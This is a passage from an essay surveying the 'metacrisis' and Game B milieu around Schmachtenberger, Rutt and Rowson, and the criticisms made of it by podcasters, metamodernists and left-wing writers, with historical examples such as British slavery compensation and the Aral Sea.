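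In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber explains how a speaker can gain uncritical admirers without deceiving anyone or behaving like a cult leader. When a listener who already trusts the speaker can't follow a sentence, he assumes it must be worth the trouble, works to find a meaning, and credits the speaker with whatever he finds. If his friends have done the same, their admiration seems to confirm his judgment. Long interviews with an admiring host encourage this effect, while the Consilience Project's collective authorship works against it.

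The circle responded to the podcast better than the typical guru Kavanagh and Browne describe, who says he wants honest criticism and then dismisses it. Wheal accepted an invitation to reply. In Decoding the Gurus' *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022), the hosts call their coverage "relatively scathing" and praise his good grace, although the conversation soon moved to COVID and the universities. David Fuller, who founded Rebel Wisdom and had become known for similar interviews, questioned Kavanagh in Rebel Wisdom's *Criticism online gurus Chris Kavanagh* and wrote a long analysis of the podcast.

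In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander makes a more general complaint about Kavanagh's approach. He recalls being impressed as a teenager by arguments that Atlantis was real. When he looked for sceptics' answers, he found people laughing at anyone who believed them. Ridicule may deter people who aren't yet interested, but someone convinced by the argument about rivalry and technology needs to hear which premise is wrong.

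### Critics from nearby

Several people closer to the circle have criticised the arguments themselves. In *What's a Meta For?*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff complains that Game B has no real theory of change. He says its believers want to discard everything before the present century like the first stage of a rocket. This is a little unfair, since the four-stage plan does set out first steps, including paying off debts and learning to weld. But Rutt had conceded the main point in 2019, when he said that many of those involved had "never seen a reasonable path" from Game A to Game B.

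In *Nordic Ideology* (2019), Hanzi Freinacht, the pen name of Daniel Görtz and Emil Ejner Friis, distinguishes three responses to competition. "Game denial" means acting as if people could simply stop competing, and anyone who hopes to end rivalry altogether risks it. "Game acceptance" means putting up with competition as it is. Freinacht recommends "game change", which means changing the rules so that competition does less damage. For example, two carmakers might compete under a strict limit on exhaust fumes.

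Freinacht is a leading writer on metamodernism, a movement that tries to combine modern confidence in progress with postmodern suspicion of it, often by moving back and forth between the two. Systems Souls Society's *Is oscillation the beating heart of Metamodernism?*, an essay on the website of Rowson's own charity, objects that this oscillation produces indeterminacy instead of a synthesis. For example, a minister who alternates between supporting and opposing a ban on a technology hasn't reconciled the two positions, and officials won't know whether to enforce the ban.

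Outside scholars seem to have paid the milieu little attention. The fullest map of it is a 2025 white paper by Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin, who share many of the milieu's aims.

### Capitalism and class

Brent Cooper, a political sociologist who runs a small think tank, criticises metamodernism from the left. According to Integral World, a website that publishes debate about Ken Wilber's ideas, Cooper argues that metamodernism can't stay "neutral, abstract, or managerial" in a world of structural injustice without becoming part of the problem. Rutt interviewed him on The Jim Rutt Show in 2020, and Vervaeke said in *Metamodernism and critiquing the IDW w/ Brent Cooper*, an episode of Voices with Vervaeke, that the community should hear more from him.

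The corresponding charge against "metacrisis" is that it avoids naming capitalism and class. Rowson reports that Vinay Gupta accused people who say "polycrisis" of burying "the bodies of systemic failure under the mantle of complexity". A socialist could say the same about a "multifaceted delusion". In *Cannibal Capitalism* (2022), the philosopher Nancy Fraser also traces several crises to one source, but she identifies it as capitalism. She argues that capitalism relies on things it doesn't pay to replace, such as nature, unpaid care at home and the public institutions that protect property.

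On capitalism, the charge is unfair to Schmachtenberger. He told Rutt that the world can't produce some important things "inside of capitalism", and that he knew of no workable model that kept private property. He only declined to call his alternative Marxism or socialism, because he thinks a body shares its resources in a more complex way than any of these systems.

The charge about class is stronger. Schmachtenberger argued to Rutt that even the richest people would be better off in the new civilization. He said a billionaire can't buy the best phone science could make, because rival companies own the necessary patents, and can't buy his way out of a world war. Rutt doubted that this would convince the investor Peter Thiel. Schmachtenberger answered that he had talked with many people of that class, and that many of them saw the problem but didn't know how to start a new system, which he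 called another multipolar trap.

If he is right, the rich are like the firms that would all welcome clean water. If the left is right, many of them are more like the firms that profit by poisoning a town downstream, and they will fight any change, however well anyone explains it. Plantation owners were like this second group. They didn't want slavery to end, so ending it meant defeating or paying them, not helping them coordinate. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the owners, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

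Capitalism doesn't explain everything either. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, though no private owner profited. The sea, then one of the world's largest lakes, has since lost about nine-tenths of its area. The Soviet Union also built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads because it feared a rival, and it would have feared that rival whoever owned the factories.
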